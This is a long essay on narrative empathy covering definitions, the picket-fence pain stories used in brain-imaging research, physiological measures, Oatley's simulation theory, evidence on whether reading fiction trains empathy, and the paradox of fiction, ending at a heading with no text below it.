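# Narrative empathy: what readers feel when they read about another's pain

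## What is narrative empathy, and how can a reader's feeling be measured?

Narrative empathy is sharing or echoing the feelings of a person in a story. The story may be a novel, a news report or a patient's account of an illness, and the person may be real or invented. Literary critics, philosophers and psychologists study it, in large part because readers often report that they flinch, grieve or feel sick in response to words alone, without the face and the cry that a witness to an accident would see and hear.

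For the brain-imaging experiment in *How We Know It Hurts*, Bruneau, Dufour and Saxe (2013) wrote 96 stories of about 47 words each. In one, a kindergartner named Bill wants to show a friend how fast he can walk along a picket fence. He stumbles onto a sharp picket, which goes through his leg, and the story ends with him hanging there. A separate group of people rated the stories online, using nine-point scales from "none at all" to "extreme". On average, they rated Bill's physical pain at 8.2 and his emotional suffering at 6.3.

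The four sentences about Bill contain no word for pain or fear, so the raters had to infer both. The researchers asked them how much pain *the main character* was in, not what they felt themselves, so a rater could have answered 9 while feeling nothing, or 6 while feeling ill.

### Four responses to one story

The two ratings record **mentalizing**, which means working out what another person thinks or feels, with or without feeling it oneself. A reader of Bill's story can work out, without being upset, that the leg must hurt terribly and that a small child in that position would panic. The reader may also guess that Bill is embarrassed to have fallen in front of a friend he meant to impress. Bruneau and colleagues observe that understanding another's suffering is presumably as important to an interrogator as to a social worker.

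**Affective empathy** is feeling something similar to what another person feels, because they feel it. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, uses a definition with four conditions: the empathizer is in an emotional state, that state resembles the other person's, observing or imagining the other person's state caused it, and the empathizer knows that the other person is its source. The last condition separates empathy from emotional contagion, such as a newborn crying because another newborn is crying.

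The requirement that the two feelings resemble each other is hard to apply to readers, since Bill has a picket through his leg and the reader is unhurt. Researchers disagree about how similar the two states must be, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*. Some require very similar states. The psychologist Martin Hoffman required only a feeling that fits the other person's situation better than one's own, so one can empathize with a child who is playing happily, unaware that it is seriously ill. The choice of definition matters for stories because readers often see trouble coming before the characters do. A reader who dreads the fall while Bill is still showing off is empathizing by Hoffman's definition but not by the strict one.

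**Empathic concern** is feeling sorry for someone and wanting things to be better for them. A reader who feels it wants somebody to lift Bill down. Bill himself feels nothing like this sorrow, but concern doesn't require the two feelings to match. A fairly detached recognition that the child needs help may be enough to produce it.

In **personal distress**, the reader is upset by another's suffering but attends to their own discomfort. Psychologists have measured it with adjectives such as "alarmed", "upset" and "troubled". It typically leads to escape. A reader who cannot bear the third sentence and puts the page down may look like the most empathic reader, but has stopped thinking about Bill.

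There is reasonable evidence that these four responses are distinct. Singer describes an experiment in which participants watched emotional videos while training first in empathy and then in compassion, which is Singer's term for empathic concern. Empathy training increased their negative feelings, and compassion training then returned those feelings to baseline and increased positive ones. Singer also reports no significant correlation between how strongly people empathize and how well they mentalize, and describes psychopathy as leaving mentalizing intact while reducing the propensity to empathize, so a reader with psychopathic traits could presumably rate Bill's pain as accurately as anyone.

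Outside the laboratory, these responses occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mourner at the funeral of a friend's child, who may catch the sadness in the room, imagine what the parents feel, feel sorry for them and also resent losing a working day. A reader can have the same mixture of responses to a single story, which is the main reason they are difficult to measure.

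The literary scholar Suzanne Keen published a theory of narrative empathy in 2006. *Narrative Empathy*, Keen's entry in the Living Handbook of Narratology, defines it as "the sharing of feeling and perspective-taking" that comes from reading, watching, hearing or imagining narratives about another's situation. The definition covers both true and invented stories, although most of the theory concerns novels and films. Keen leaves the question of which kind moves people more to future experiments. Keen also warns that no text inspires empathy in all its readers, which applies to the field's many hypotheses about which narrative techniques work. Perspective-taking is close to mentalizing and can be tested with a comprehension question, but the sharing of feeling is much harder to establish.

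### Where the word comes from

People discussed narrative empathy long before English had the word "empathy". Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), used "sympathy" for fellow-feeling with any passion. He applied it to characters in stories just as he did to real people, writing that our joy when the heroes of tragedy or romance escape is "as sincere as our grief for their distress". Smith thought that sympathy arises less from seeing a passion than from the situation that caused it, which would help to explain how a story about a fence can work without emotion words. "Empathy" entered English in the first decade of the twentieth century as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", a term from the psychology of art. The usual account credits the psychologist Edward Titchener, who used it in lectures published in 1909. Lanzoni (2012), in *Empathy in Translation*,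 shows that James Ward at Cambridge made the same translation. Maignant, in *S. Lanzoni, Empathy. A History*, a notice of Lanzoni's later book, puts the word's first appearance in 1908. In Titchener's laboratory the term meant projecting imagined bodily movements, and the feelings that go with them, into an object, and it had little to do with kindness or understanding other minds. But Titchener also applied it to reading. Rae Greiner, in *1909*, points to a passage where Titchener claimed that an author's choice and arrangement of words could change a reader's breathing, muscle tension and facial expression, a claim that laboratories can now test.

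### The two sides of pain

Pain has a sensory side, which includes its strength, duration and location, and an affective side. The affective side is its unpleasantness, the quality that makes a person want it to stop. According to *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing*, the distinction goes back to a model that Ronald Melzack and Kenneth Casey proposed in 1968, in which different brain systems handle the two sides. People's ratings of intensity and unpleasantness usually rise together, but they can diverge. *Pain and the emotional brain* notes that pain from ill health, for example, tends to get higher ratings of unpleasantness.

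The unpleasantness of pain is different from the "emotional suffering" that raters scored at 6.3, though the two are easy to confuse. The unpleasantness comes from the wound in Bill's leg. He could have felt the same terror and embarrassment if he had been hanging from the fence by his coat, because those feelings come from his situation. The difference is clearer in another story, where a doctor tells a father and his son Zack that Zack has an incurable cancer and six months to live. Raters gave Zack 8.7 for suffering and only 4.6 for physical pain.

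When researchers scan people's brains while they are in pain, and again while someone else is in pain, they find activity in some of the same places. These are chiefly the anterior insula, part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the anterior middle cingulate cortex, on the inner surface where the two hemispheres face each other. Together they make up most of what researchers call the shared pain network. The overlap is well documented, and *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (Fallon, Roberts and Stancak, 2020) examined its extent using 39 studies of observed pain with 1,112 participants. Singer associates these regions with the emotional side of pain, and reports that the touch and movement areas that respond to one's own injury did not respond in the same way to another person's. If that is right, a reader who shares any of Bill's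 pain shares its awfulness but feels nothing in the leg.

### What each measure can show

**Ratings** are the only measure in which readers are asked about the feeling directly, and what they measure depends on the question. "How much pain was he in?" tests mentalizing. "How upset are you?" gets closer to the reader's own state, but a person who answers 7 may be sorry for Bill, horrified by the wound, or willing to say what a decent person ought to say. People also use scales loosely. One of the 96 stories is about a woman with a history of back trouble who wakes up with *no* back pain, and raters still gave her 3.3 out of 9 for physical pain, probably because the story mentions backs and an old accident. Stories rated high for suffering also tended to be rated vivid and "movie-like", with a correlation of 0.76, so a high score for one may partly reflect the other.

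**Functional MRI** tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells by several seconds. Bruneau and colleagues recorded an image of the brain every two seconds while each story stayed on the screen for 16, and they modelled the response to each story as a single block. That design can show that a painful story engages a region more than a mild one does, but it cannot isolate the response to the moment when the picket goes in. A scan also cannot show what the activity is for. Inferring a mental state from activity in a region is called reverse inference, and it is only as reliable as the region is selective. The anterior insula is not very selective. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* cites evidence that its left side responds to negative stimuli in general. The task people are given can also change the response. In the experiment behind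 *What Are You Feeling?*, people showed more activity in touch and movement areas when they judged how intense another person's pain was than when they judged how unpleasant it was.

**Skin conductance** is how easily a tiny current passes between two electrodes on the skin, usually on the fingers or palm. The nerves that prepare the body for action also control the sweat glands there, so conductance rises within a few seconds of anything arousing. The measure is sensitive, hard to fake, and doesn't require the reader to answer questions. But it doesn't distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal. Fear raises it, and so do a joke, an erotic scene, a sudden noise and a deep breath. A rise at the third sentence of Bill's story shows that something there stirred the reader, but not what it was.

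**Heart rate** is harder to interpret, because two branches of the nervous system act on the heart in opposite directions. The heart tends to slow briefly when a person attends closely to something, including something unpleasant, and to speed up with alarm or effort. A reader's slower pulse might therefore be a sign of absorption, and a faster one a sign of fright or of a recent change in posture. Averaging over many readers and stories reduces the effect of incidental movement, but it does not show which interpretation is right.

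**Facial EMG** gives some indication of whether a reader's reaction is negative, which skin conductance does not. Electrodes over the frowning muscle above the eyebrow and the smiling muscle in the cheek detect activity too slight to see. The frowning muscle generally becomes more active with unpleasant material and less active with pleasant material. But people also frown when reading is difficult, as with long sentences or bad handwriting. The recording does little to distinguish among negative reactions, since pity, anger at a careless adult and disgust at the wound can all tighten the frowning muscle.

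None of these measures shows a felt state by itself. A rating is a report, and the instruments record blood flow, sweat, heartbeat and muscle activity. Combining them narrows the possibilities, especially with a good comparison. Bruneau and colleagues wrote a milder version of each harmful story, with the same characters and scene but with the pain reduced or removed. Suppose a reader says Bill's story was upsetting, and their palms sweat and their frowning muscle tenses for the harmful version but not for the mild one. The harm has then almost certainly moved this reader. These results don't show whether the reader's state resembles Bill's, because empathic concern and personal distress could produce the same recordings. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask whom the reader was upset *for*, and so rely on a rating again.

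### Text-only input and text-only systems

The people who rated Bill's story and those who read it in the scanner received text-only input, meaning a stimulus made only of words. But they had bodies, and most had probably fallen off something as children. A text-only system is one whose training and input consist entirely of text, such as a language model trained only on written material. Many current models also take in images or sound, so they are not text-only systems.

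Findings about text-only input show that readers can respond to words without an accompanying picture, face or cry, but not what experience they needed beforehand. A written recipe can make a hungry person's mouth water, but that doesn't show it would do the same for someone who had never eaten. Smith's theory gives a reason to think that responding to another's pain also depends on past experience. Smith held that imagination can copy only "the impressions of our own senses", so we form an idea of another's agony by imagining what we would feel in his place. If so, the story of the fence works by drawing on the reader's own experience of falls and cuts, which a system without senses lacks.

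Smith may be wrong about this, either in general or for systems very unlike people. Written language contains many descriptions of people in pain and of what they said and did next, which might be enough to support some of the four responses, most obviously mentalizing. But the evidence would have to come from such systems, and the methods above don't work well on them. A text-only system has no sweat glands, pulse or frowning muscle to measure. Researchers can examine its internal activity, but they face the same problem of reverse inference as with a brain scan. They can also ask it for ratings, but if it rated Bill's physical pain at 8.2, in agreement with the human raters, that wouldn't show that it felt anything, because a person can answer the same question without feeling anything.

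## In what sense is fiction a simulation?

Adam Smith thought that we come to share another person's feeling by imagining ourselves in that person's situation. The psychologist and novelist Keith Oatley has given the idea its best-known modern form. His *Why Fiction May be Twice as True as Fact* (1999) described fiction as a simulation that runs on readers' minds, as other simulations run on computers. But people use "simulation" for at least three different things, and they often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

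Oatley came to the comparison through *mimesis*, Aristotle's word for what poets and playwrights do. It is usually translated as "imitation" or "copy", but Oatley thinks "simulation" is closer. *Meetings of minds* (Oatley, 1999) shows why a copy is not enough, using a conversation that Oatley and two colleagues recorded around a complicated new photocopier. A man asks a woman to show him how to do the photocopying, and she answers "Double sided?" A reader of the exact transcript is lost after three turns, although the two speakers understood each other. To make the exchange readable, Oatley had to add what each speaker knew, wanted and was pointing at.

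A story therefore needs events and cues for putting them together. Oatley finds the same two parts in a small program that answers questions about routes on Toronto's transit system. Some of its lines name real stations, while others correspond to nothing in Toronto and only make the program run.

### From a character's goal to a reader's feeling

The main example in *The mind's flight simulator* (Oatley, 2008) is Elizabeth Bennet at the beginning of *Pride and Prejudice*. She wants to get married and goes to a dance, so a reader expects her to want to dance with eligible men. The reader takes on her goal by entering it into the mental machinery they use for their own plans, for example when they remember that a birthday card also needs a stamp. People can run this machinery forwards to see what might come of an action, or backwards to work out someone's goal from their actions. Oatley thinks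 that readers do both.

Then the most eligible man in the room turns out to be proud and standoffish. The reader appraises his behaviour, judging whether it helps or harms Elizabeth's goal, and finds that it harms it. In ordinary life, a setback to our own plans produces an emotion. Oatley proposes that a setback to a character's plan does the same when the reader has adopted that plan.

Oatley insists that the resulting emotion is the reader's own: "Not Elizabeth's emotions, but our own". On this account, the reader rebuilds the character's situation and reacts to it, and nothing passes from the character to the reader. Whether the reaction is a genuine emotion, given that the reader knows Elizabeth is invented, is a separate dispute.

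Some of Oatley's own evidence only weakly supports the theory. Oatley and Angela Biason asked 59 high-school students to read a short story about adolescence, writing E in the margin whenever they felt an emotion and M whenever a memory came to mind. One of the stories was Alice Munro's "Red Dress", about a girl who goes to a school dance afraid that she looks dreadful in the dress her mother made. Every student reported both emotions and memories. The girls marked 6.7 emotions on average and the boys 3.9. Oatley treats the number of emotions as a measure of identification with the main character, but a student could equally have written E out of pity for her, irritation with her mother, or hurt at remembering a bad evening of their own.

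A later experiment with passages from James Joyce bears more directly on the theory. Readers tended to feel fresh emotions when asked to identify with a character, and emotions that came with memories when asked to look on as spectators. If that is right, stories move people in at least two ways, and taking on a character's goals explains only one of them.

### Three meanings of one word

In 2008 Oatley and the psychologist Raymond Mar set out a broader theory in *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience*. They use "simulation" both for what a story is and for what a reader undergoes, and they then look for a basis in the brain, which adds a third meaning.

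A story can simulate social life roughly as a forecaster's model simulates the weather, by leaving things out. Someone walking out to buy a newspaper passes birds, cars and strangers, but a novelist simplifies the scene by keeping only the details that matter to somebody's goals. A novelist also compresses, fitting the whole course of a marriage into a few hundred pages. The result is an abstraction, a pattern that may hold in other cases. Mar and Oatley compare it with the equation for a swinging pendulum, which has no term for the colour of the weight and which engineers can also apply to a car's suspension.

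Models are most useful where several processes interact. It is easy to predict that people will want to hit back at someone who harms them and to be with someone they love. It is much harder to predict what they will do when the person they love harms them, and novelists often write about such problems. But a computer model can be run again under different conditions, and a novel cannot. Reisenzein (2009) points out that a single literary work describes only one possible course of events, so it is less revealing for testing a hypothesis than many scenarios that a researcher has varied deliberately.

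"Simulation" can also mean imagining a situation, including what it would be like to be in it. This goes beyond a **situation model**, comprehension researchers' term for a reader's mental representation of the events, people and places in a text. A reader needs a situation model to know that Bill is on the fence and not under it, but doesn't need to imagine being up there, and somebody skimming for the plot probably won't.

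Neuroscientists use "simulation" to mean the re-use of brain systems, which a reader might not notice at all. Brain areas used for seeing or moving may also be active when a person only imagines doing so. Mar and Oatley cite experiments with that result and suggest that reading could work similarly. A separate literature covers the stronger hypothesis of embodied simulation, that we understand other people's actions and feelings by re-using our own bodily and brain states.

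A story can be a simulation in one of these senses but not in another. Mar and Oatley think romance novels bear little resemblance to real relationships, yet many readers become absorbed in them, so the novels prompt vivid imagining but are poor models. A court transcript might describe a divorce accurately but move almost no one. If a single verb such as "kick" is enough to engage brain areas that control movement, the brain can re-use a system without a story.

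As a model, the story of Bill and the picket fence describes a child who takes a risk because another child is watching. One could check that pattern against real children in a playground without asking whether any reader felt anything. Bruneau and colleagues' milder versions of their stories come close to what Reisenzein asks for, since they keep the scene and change the injury.

A reader who imagines the scene, by contrast, wants to reach the end of the fence quickly, feels the stumble as the end of that plan, and perhaps feels some of the fright and embarrassment of being stuck there in front of a friend. Another reader might imagine it all from the friend's position on the ground. Whether either reader's brain re-uses its pain systems is a separate question, because a scanner might detect re-use in a reader who pictured nothing, or fail to detect it in one who pictured the whole scene.

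The example also shows a gap in Oatley's account. The account fits Bill's fright and embarrassment, which depend on what he was trying to do, but not his pain, because a picket through the leg hurts whatever his goals are. One could credit Bill with a standing goal of staying uninjured, but the unpleasantness of a wound isn't disappointment at failing to avoid one. To explain bodily pain, the theory has to be supplemented, either with the reader's memories of being hurt, as Smith would expect, or with the re-use of brain systems.

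The story of Zack, the boy with incurable cancer, is the opposite case, because most of his suffering presumably comes from the future he has lost. A reader who has taken on his hopes has most of what Oatley's account requires.

### When the reader knows more than the character

Suppose that the doctor had spoken to the father alone, while Zack sat in the waiting room planning his summer. Many readers would pity Zack, all the more because of his good mood. But if their feelings came entirely from adopting his goals and seeing events as he sees them, they should be looking forward to the summer too. The philosopher Noël Carroll makes the same point with a swimmer who splashes about happily while the audience, seeing a shark close in, is afraid.

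This is the main objection to simulation as an account of what readers feel, and it is a good one. Cases like Zack's are common because storytellers often let the audience learn things before the characters do.

Oatley replies that readers can identify with a character but can also be spectators, invisible visitors in the characters' lives whose main emotion is sympathy. Oatley describes a spectrum between the two positions and thinks that the best writers keep readers moving along it. A spectator still relies partly on simulation. To find the waiting room sad, a reader has to grasp what Zack is hoping for, which they do by simulating how his plans would play out. Their pity depends on having that hope in mind together with the bad news, which comes from the narrator.

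Mar and Oatley also cite a film experiment by Sapolski. Two versions of an erotic scene began identically, but then one showed what one of the actors would see, while the other showed one of the partners from outside. Judging by viewers' heart rates, the version from the actor's position did not work well. An unpublished study of sexual arousal is weak evidence about pity, but it counts against the simple idea that people feel more the closer they come to taking a character's place.

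I think the reply succeeds only by giving up the claim that simulation alone explains why a reader wants a character to succeed. A reader can simulate a poisoner's plan in full detail and be relieved when it fails. The wish for a character to succeed has to come from something else, such as liking the character or caring about people in trouble generally. Mar and Oatley partly concede this when they write about following the plans of a *liked* character. They also write that the feelings we have in empathy are "not exactly pain, joy, or anger". A reader's sorrow for the cheerful Zack is only empathic concern on the strict definition of empathy, but it counts as empathy on Martin Hoffman's looser one.

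### Which techniques bring readers closer?

If readers feel partly by taking up a character's position, the way a writer sets up that position ought to matter. Suzanne Keen collected the techniques that critics most often credit with producing empathy, including first-person narration, direct access to a character's thoughts and encouragement to identify with the character. She offers these links as hypotheses for experiments to test. Oatley similarly expects third-person narration to make readers more likely to watch a character, and first-person narration or stream of consciousness to make them more likely to identify with one.

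Keen distinguishes empathy from identification, and notes in the Living Handbook of Narratology that a spontaneous moment of empathy may come first and lead the reader to identify afterwards. This fits poorly with Oatley's sequence, in which the reader takes on the character's goals before anything can go wrong with them. Bill's story seems to fit Keen's order at least as well, since a reader may wince at the picket without having cared about Bill's standing with his friend.

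In 2016 Franziska Hartung and colleagues tested the effect of pronouns. They gave people literary stories in which the main character was either "I" or "he/she", and recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating, as a measure of arousal. Readers reported more immersion in the first-person versions, particularly more absorption in the story world and more mental imagery. The skin conductance results tentatively suggested more arousal with the third person. Readers liked both versions about equally. Neither the immersion ratings nor skin conductance shows whether readers shared the character's feelings.

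Changing "I" to "he" is also different from removing a character's thoughts. Van Lissa, Caracciolo and colleagues designed an experiment that varied only the grammatical person. Some readers read the first chapter of Knut Hamsun's novel *Hunger* in the first person, narrated by a struggling writer who is erratic and possibly unreliable. Others read a third-person version that still kept to what the writer perceives and thinks. The choice of narrator also matters, because closeness to such a man may give readers more reasons to hold back.

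More access to characters' thoughts isn't always better for mentalizing. Mar and Oatley describe an experiment in which Peskin and Astington gave preschoolers storybooks with either many words for mental states or none. The children whose books had none did better on a later test of false belief, which checks whether a child understands that people can act on mistaken beliefs. The researchers had expected roughly the opposite. They concluded that these children learned more because they had to work out the characters' minds for themselves. Adults reading about Bill have to do the same kind of work.

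Some of Keen's hypotheses concern failures of empathy. A reader may feel nothing, perhaps because the situation is too foreign. Mar and Oatley cite a study by Melanie Green in which readers of a story about a gay man at a fraternity reunion reported more **transportation**, meaning absorption in the story, if they already knew gay men or fraternity life. A reader may also feel something strongly and get it wrong, which Keen calls empathic inaccuracy. Since a reader can't ask a character what they feel, as one could ask a living person, the only checks are the text, the author's intentions and other readers, and these may disagree.

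Keen at first left personal distress out of the theory, but *Theories of Narrative Empathy* includes it as an aversive form of empathic response. That seems right for stories about pain in particular.

### Does reading fiction train empathy?

Oatley predicts that people who spend time in fiction's simulations of social life will become more socially skilled, just as time in a flight simulator helps people learn to fly. Oatley (2016), in *Fiction*, suggests that practice at inference could be one reason, because understanding a character takes the same guesswork as understanding someone in conversation.

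The first tests compared people's reading habits with their scores on social tasks. Mar, Oatley and colleagues used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people see photographs of eyes and choose which of four words, such as "flustered" or "joking", fits the expression. People who read mostly fiction did better than people who read mostly nonfiction. Chang (2026), in *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, reports a correlation of 0.20 between fiction reading and test scores among 94 people, after controlling for how much nonfiction they read. In a second study of 252 people, the correlation between fiction reading and social ability was 0.14 after controlling for personality and gender. These correlations are small and could arise because people who are good at reading others enjoy novels.

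An experiment can settle the direction of causation. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano published five experiments in which people read a short piece of literary fiction, something else, or nothing, and then took tests of mentalizing such as the eyes test. Those who read literary fiction scored higher. Chang calculates the effect in the largest experiment, with 356 people, as a Hedges' *g* of 0.52, which means the two groups' averages differed by about half a standard deviation. That is a remarkable difference for a few minutes' reading.

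Other researchers mostly failed to find a similar effect. Chang lists a Dutch replication with an effect of −0.02 and a German experiment in which 224 readers showed no difference between conditions. Three later American replications produced small and inconsistent effects, and the one that Chang includes in the average has a *g* of 0.19. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 14 experimental studies, including unpublished data, David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir found that reading fiction improved performance on social-cognitive tests by about 0.15. If that estimate is right, the effect is real but too small to notice in a friend.

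Most of these tests came immediately after the reading. Bal and Veltkamp (2013), in *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?*, looked for an effect that took time to develop and depended on transportation. Students read at home, on a computer, either the first part of a Sherlock Holmes story or newspaper reports about riots in Libya and the nuclear disaster in Japan. Before reading, straight afterwards and a week later, they filled in a questionnaire on empathic concern, with items such as "I am often quite touched by things that I see happen".

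Reading fiction made no difference by itself at either point. But among the 66 students in this study, fiction readers who were more moved by the story tended to score slightly higher a week later, relative to their starting scores. The newspaper readers showed no such pattern. A second study, with 97 students and the opening of José Saramago's *Blindness*, did not clearly reproduce the gain. Its main finding was a drop in empathic concern among fiction readers who had not been absorbed in the story.

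This evidence is weak. The interaction between fiction and transportation explained about one per cent of the differences in final scores in each study. Bal and Veltkamp also measured transportation rather than manipulating it, so the absorbed readers may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the story.

Oatley describes another attempt, by Maja Djikic and colleagues, that tracked emotions during reading and changes afterwards. People read either Chekhov's "The Lady with the Little Dog" or Djikic's rewrite of it as a divorce-court transcript, with the same events and length. Those who read Chekhov's story changed their answers to a personality questionnaire more, though in different directions, and the emotions they had felt while reading accounted for the change. But the study counted any shift in answers, so if emotion had only made people answer less consistently, that would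 have looked like a change in personality.

The best evidence for a lasting effect concerns attitudes. Mar and Oatley cite a 1978 study by Katz and Zalk in which a single 15-minute story with African-American characters reduced prejudice in highly prejudiced white children. The difference was still there four months later. This change in attitude is valuable, but it isn't the general skill that the flight simulator comparison predicts.

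### How far to trust the 2026 review

Chang's review, published in September 2026, is the most recent attempt to pool the evidence. Chang found 21 eligible studies and combined 14 effects from 12 of them, which gave an overall *g* of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.35). The effect was 0.27 for mentalizing and 0.19 for affective and prosocial outcomes together. Chang concludes that gains in affective empathy are more selective and depend more on the reader's engagement. The pooled figures don't establish this, because the difference between 0.27 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34). The claim rests instead on individual studies such as Bal and Veltkamp's.

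More seriously, Chang was the sole author and did not register the review's plan in advance, which leaves room for choices that favour a result. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would produce (*I*² of 85%), so the average doesn't describe any particular kind of reading very well.

Three of the 14 effects that went into the average don't belong there, because they don't measure how much empathy people gain from reading a story. One is a correlation between moral identity and prosocial behaviour, which doesn't involve reading. It comes from a Chinese survey of 602 people that supplied three of the 14 effects. Another compares more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones on their beliefs about a psychiatric patient, and the third concerns changes in how readers saw themselves.

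The arithmetic is also doubtful. Chang reports a pooled effect of 0.20 for the three results on "prosocial reading", meaning texts written to show good behaviour. The only three such results on the list come from the Chinese survey and are 0.21, 0.30 and 0.49. An average cannot be lower than every number in it, and converting the correlations to *g* would make them larger. The abstract's figure for all correlational research also matches the result of a single study, including its confidence interval.

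So the estimate of 0.23 should be given little weight, and it is no reason to raise Dodell-Feder and Tamir's estimate of 0.15. Reading fiction may slightly and temporarily improve performance on mentalizing tests, but the evidence that it lastingly increases affective empathy is weak.

### Feeling during reading and skill afterwards

These results have little bearing on whether readers feel anything as they read. A trainee pilot can be terrified in a simulator and learn nothing, or learn a great deal without any fear. Similarly, a reader could weep over Zack without getting better at reading strangers' faces.

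The tests that researchers give people after reading are also poor measures of what happened while they read. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* (Gasser, Dammert and Murphy, 2022) describes the eyes test, in which people pick the word for what someone in a photograph may be thinking or feeling, and notes that studies of empathy often rely on self-reports about things such as perspective-taking and concern. But a person can name a feeling without sharing it, and a general self-description ("I am often quite touched") may not change after one sad chapter.

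A feeling need last only while someone is reading, but a skill has to last for days and transfer to real people, whose thoughts no narrator explains.

In Bal and Veltkamp's second study, many students felt something for the man in *Blindness* who suddenly goes blind at a traffic light, but their general view of how much they care about other people hardly changed. The transportation scale mostly measured feeling, with items such as "I felt sorry for some of the characters in the text". The average answer was 2.9 out of 5, higher for *Blindness* than for the newspaper. Average empathic concern, measured three times over the week, went from 3.61 to 3.58 to 3.54.

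## Is sorrow for someone who does not exist a real emotion?

Many of the students who read the opening of *Blindness* felt something for a man who never existed, and presumably they all knew that he never existed. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of fiction. It consists of three claims, each of them plausible, that cannot all be true:

- We have genuine emotions about fictional characters.
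- We do not believe that fictional characters exist.
- We can have genuine emotions only about things that we believe to exist.

The philosopher Colin Radford raised the puzzle in the first half of Radford and Weston's *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975). He argued mostly from examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction*, later writers put the puzzle into the three-claim form.

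### The man with no sister

Radford imagines a man who tells you a harrowing story about his sister and then, once you are harrowed, admits that he has no sister. Radford thinks that you can no longer feel harrowed, though you may be embarrassed at having been fooled. He thinks the same of someone who weeps over a report of terrible suffering and then learns that it is false. He concludes that the thought of another person's torment can distress us only if we believe the torment is real. Historical plays and documentaries fit this view, since they remind us of real people. But audiences also weep when Tybalt kills Mercutio in *Romeo and Juliet*, even though Mercutio never existed.

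Radford considers several explanations and rejects them all. One is that we get caught up and forget that we are watching a play, but adults don't shout warnings or try to climb onto the stage, as small children do at a pantomime. Another is that we weep for the living people who suffer as Anna Karenina did. Radford accepts that her story wouldn't move us if nobody could suffer in that way, but insists that we weep for *her*.

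The most awkward cases for Radford are those in ordinary life where people cry although nothing bad has happened. A man imagines his sister's plane crashing and his mother's grief, and he tears up. Radford finds this maudlin but intelligible, because a real person might really die like that. Radford then changes the example so that the man weeps at how awful it would have been if his sister had been unable to have children, when in fact she has six. Radford can make sense of these tears only by supposing that the man imagines this so vividly that it seems real for a moment. This is a large concession, since a large part of a novelist's job is to make ordinary readers imagine things vividly.

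Radford concludes that being moved by fiction is natural but "involves us in inconsistency and so incoherence". He doesn't doubt that we feel sorrow for Mercutio, and he denies that we need to believe in Mercutio to weep for him. He compares us to a tennis player who sees the ball heading into the net and jumps a little to lift it over. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction*, Radford wrote in 1977 that existence beliefs are necessary for being "unpuzzlingly, rationally, or coherently frightened", which leaves open that we can be frightened incoherently without them.

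Michael Weston makes the best objection in his reply, the second half of the 1975 publication. Belief may be necessary for sorrow over a report, which we take to be true, but not for sorrow over a play, where the question of truth never comes up. A spectator who is sad at Mercutio's death needn't half believe that someone is dying, or that the theatre has become Renaissance Verona. Weston adds that the two kinds of sorrow differ as their objects do. Nobody feels ashamed of their cowardice in failing to save Mercutio, as a bystander at a real fight might. So sorrow for Mercutio could be coherent in its own way, rather than a mistaken form of sorrow for a real young man.

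An experiment by Appel and Maleckar gives Weston some support. They introduced stories to readers as non-fiction, fiction or fake, meaning apparently factual but untrue. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2014), people became absorbed more easily in stories labelled factual or fictional than in those labelled fake. Readers of fictional and fake stories both know that the events didn't happen, so disbelief alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps the story about the sister stops moving us because we resent the liar, and not because there is no sister. The result is only suggestive, though, because absorption is different from sorrow.

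### Charles and the green slime

Kendall Walton avoids the paradox by denying that the emotion is genuine. *Fearing Fictions* (1978) gives the example of Charles, who shrieks in the cinema as green slime comes straight at the camera. Walton treats it as common sense that fear involves believing that one is in danger, and reasons that "Charles does not believe that he is in danger; so he is not afraid". Charles instead has **quasi-fear**, the pounding heart and sensations of fear without the belief.

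Walton's explanation of quasi-fear starts from children's games. Children who agree that a couch is a house make it true, within the game, that they are indoors. Walton thinks that a film or a novel is a prop in a similar game, and that the audience's own reactions are part of the game too. Charles's quasi-fear makes it true in his game that the slime terrifies him, and a reader's tears make it true in hers that she pities Anna, though neither is faking the reaction. The theory explains why Charles stays in his seat, and why people pay for experiences they would avoid in life.

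Critics reply that crying over a novel doesn't feel like a game. Children usually know that they have started pretending, but the reader did not decide to play at being sad. Walton answers that many imaginings are spontaneous and "have a life of their own". That may be so, but it weakens his comparison with children's games, which made the theory attractive.

Stacie Friend (2022) objects that no difference in bodily changes, felt quality, motivation or evaluation separates "fictional" from "ordinary" emotions. Not acting on an emotion isn't a reliable sign that it is fictional, because some emotions about real things, such as admiration, don't lead to action either.

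Charles is also a poor model for a reader of Anna Karenina. He fears for himself, and fear for oneself plausibly requires believing that one is in danger. Pity, the emotion that matters for narrative empathy, is about what happens to somebody else. A person could agree with Walton about the slime and still hold that pity for Anna is ordinary pity.

### A thought without a belief

Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll argue that the emotion is real and doesn't require belief, because entertaining a thought is enough to cause it. In Carroll's best-known example, someone standing safely near the edge of a precipice thinks of falling and shudders, without believing they are about to fall. In the same way, the thought of Anna Karenina's despair can produce genuine pity in a reader who never believes it happened.

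The difficulty is explaining why thoughts sometimes fail to move us. After the liar confesses, his listener still has the whole story about the sister in mind. If the thought were enough to cause distress, the distress should survive the confession. Lamarque and Carroll could say that anger distracts the listener from the thought, or that nobody willingly dwells on a story told to make a fool of them. Those answers are reasonable, but they rely on the listener's attitude to the story as well as its content.

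Philosophers also disagree about what the emotion is directed at. Lamarque holds that Charles feels real fear, but of "the imagined slime" and not literally of the slime. According to *Responding to Fiction with Emotion and Imagination*, this distinction is hard to see, because fearing the slime in a film may just be fearing the imagined slime. Applied to Anna, Lamarque's view seems to imply that readers pity something in their own heads, though they would say that they pity her.

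### Imagination in place of belief

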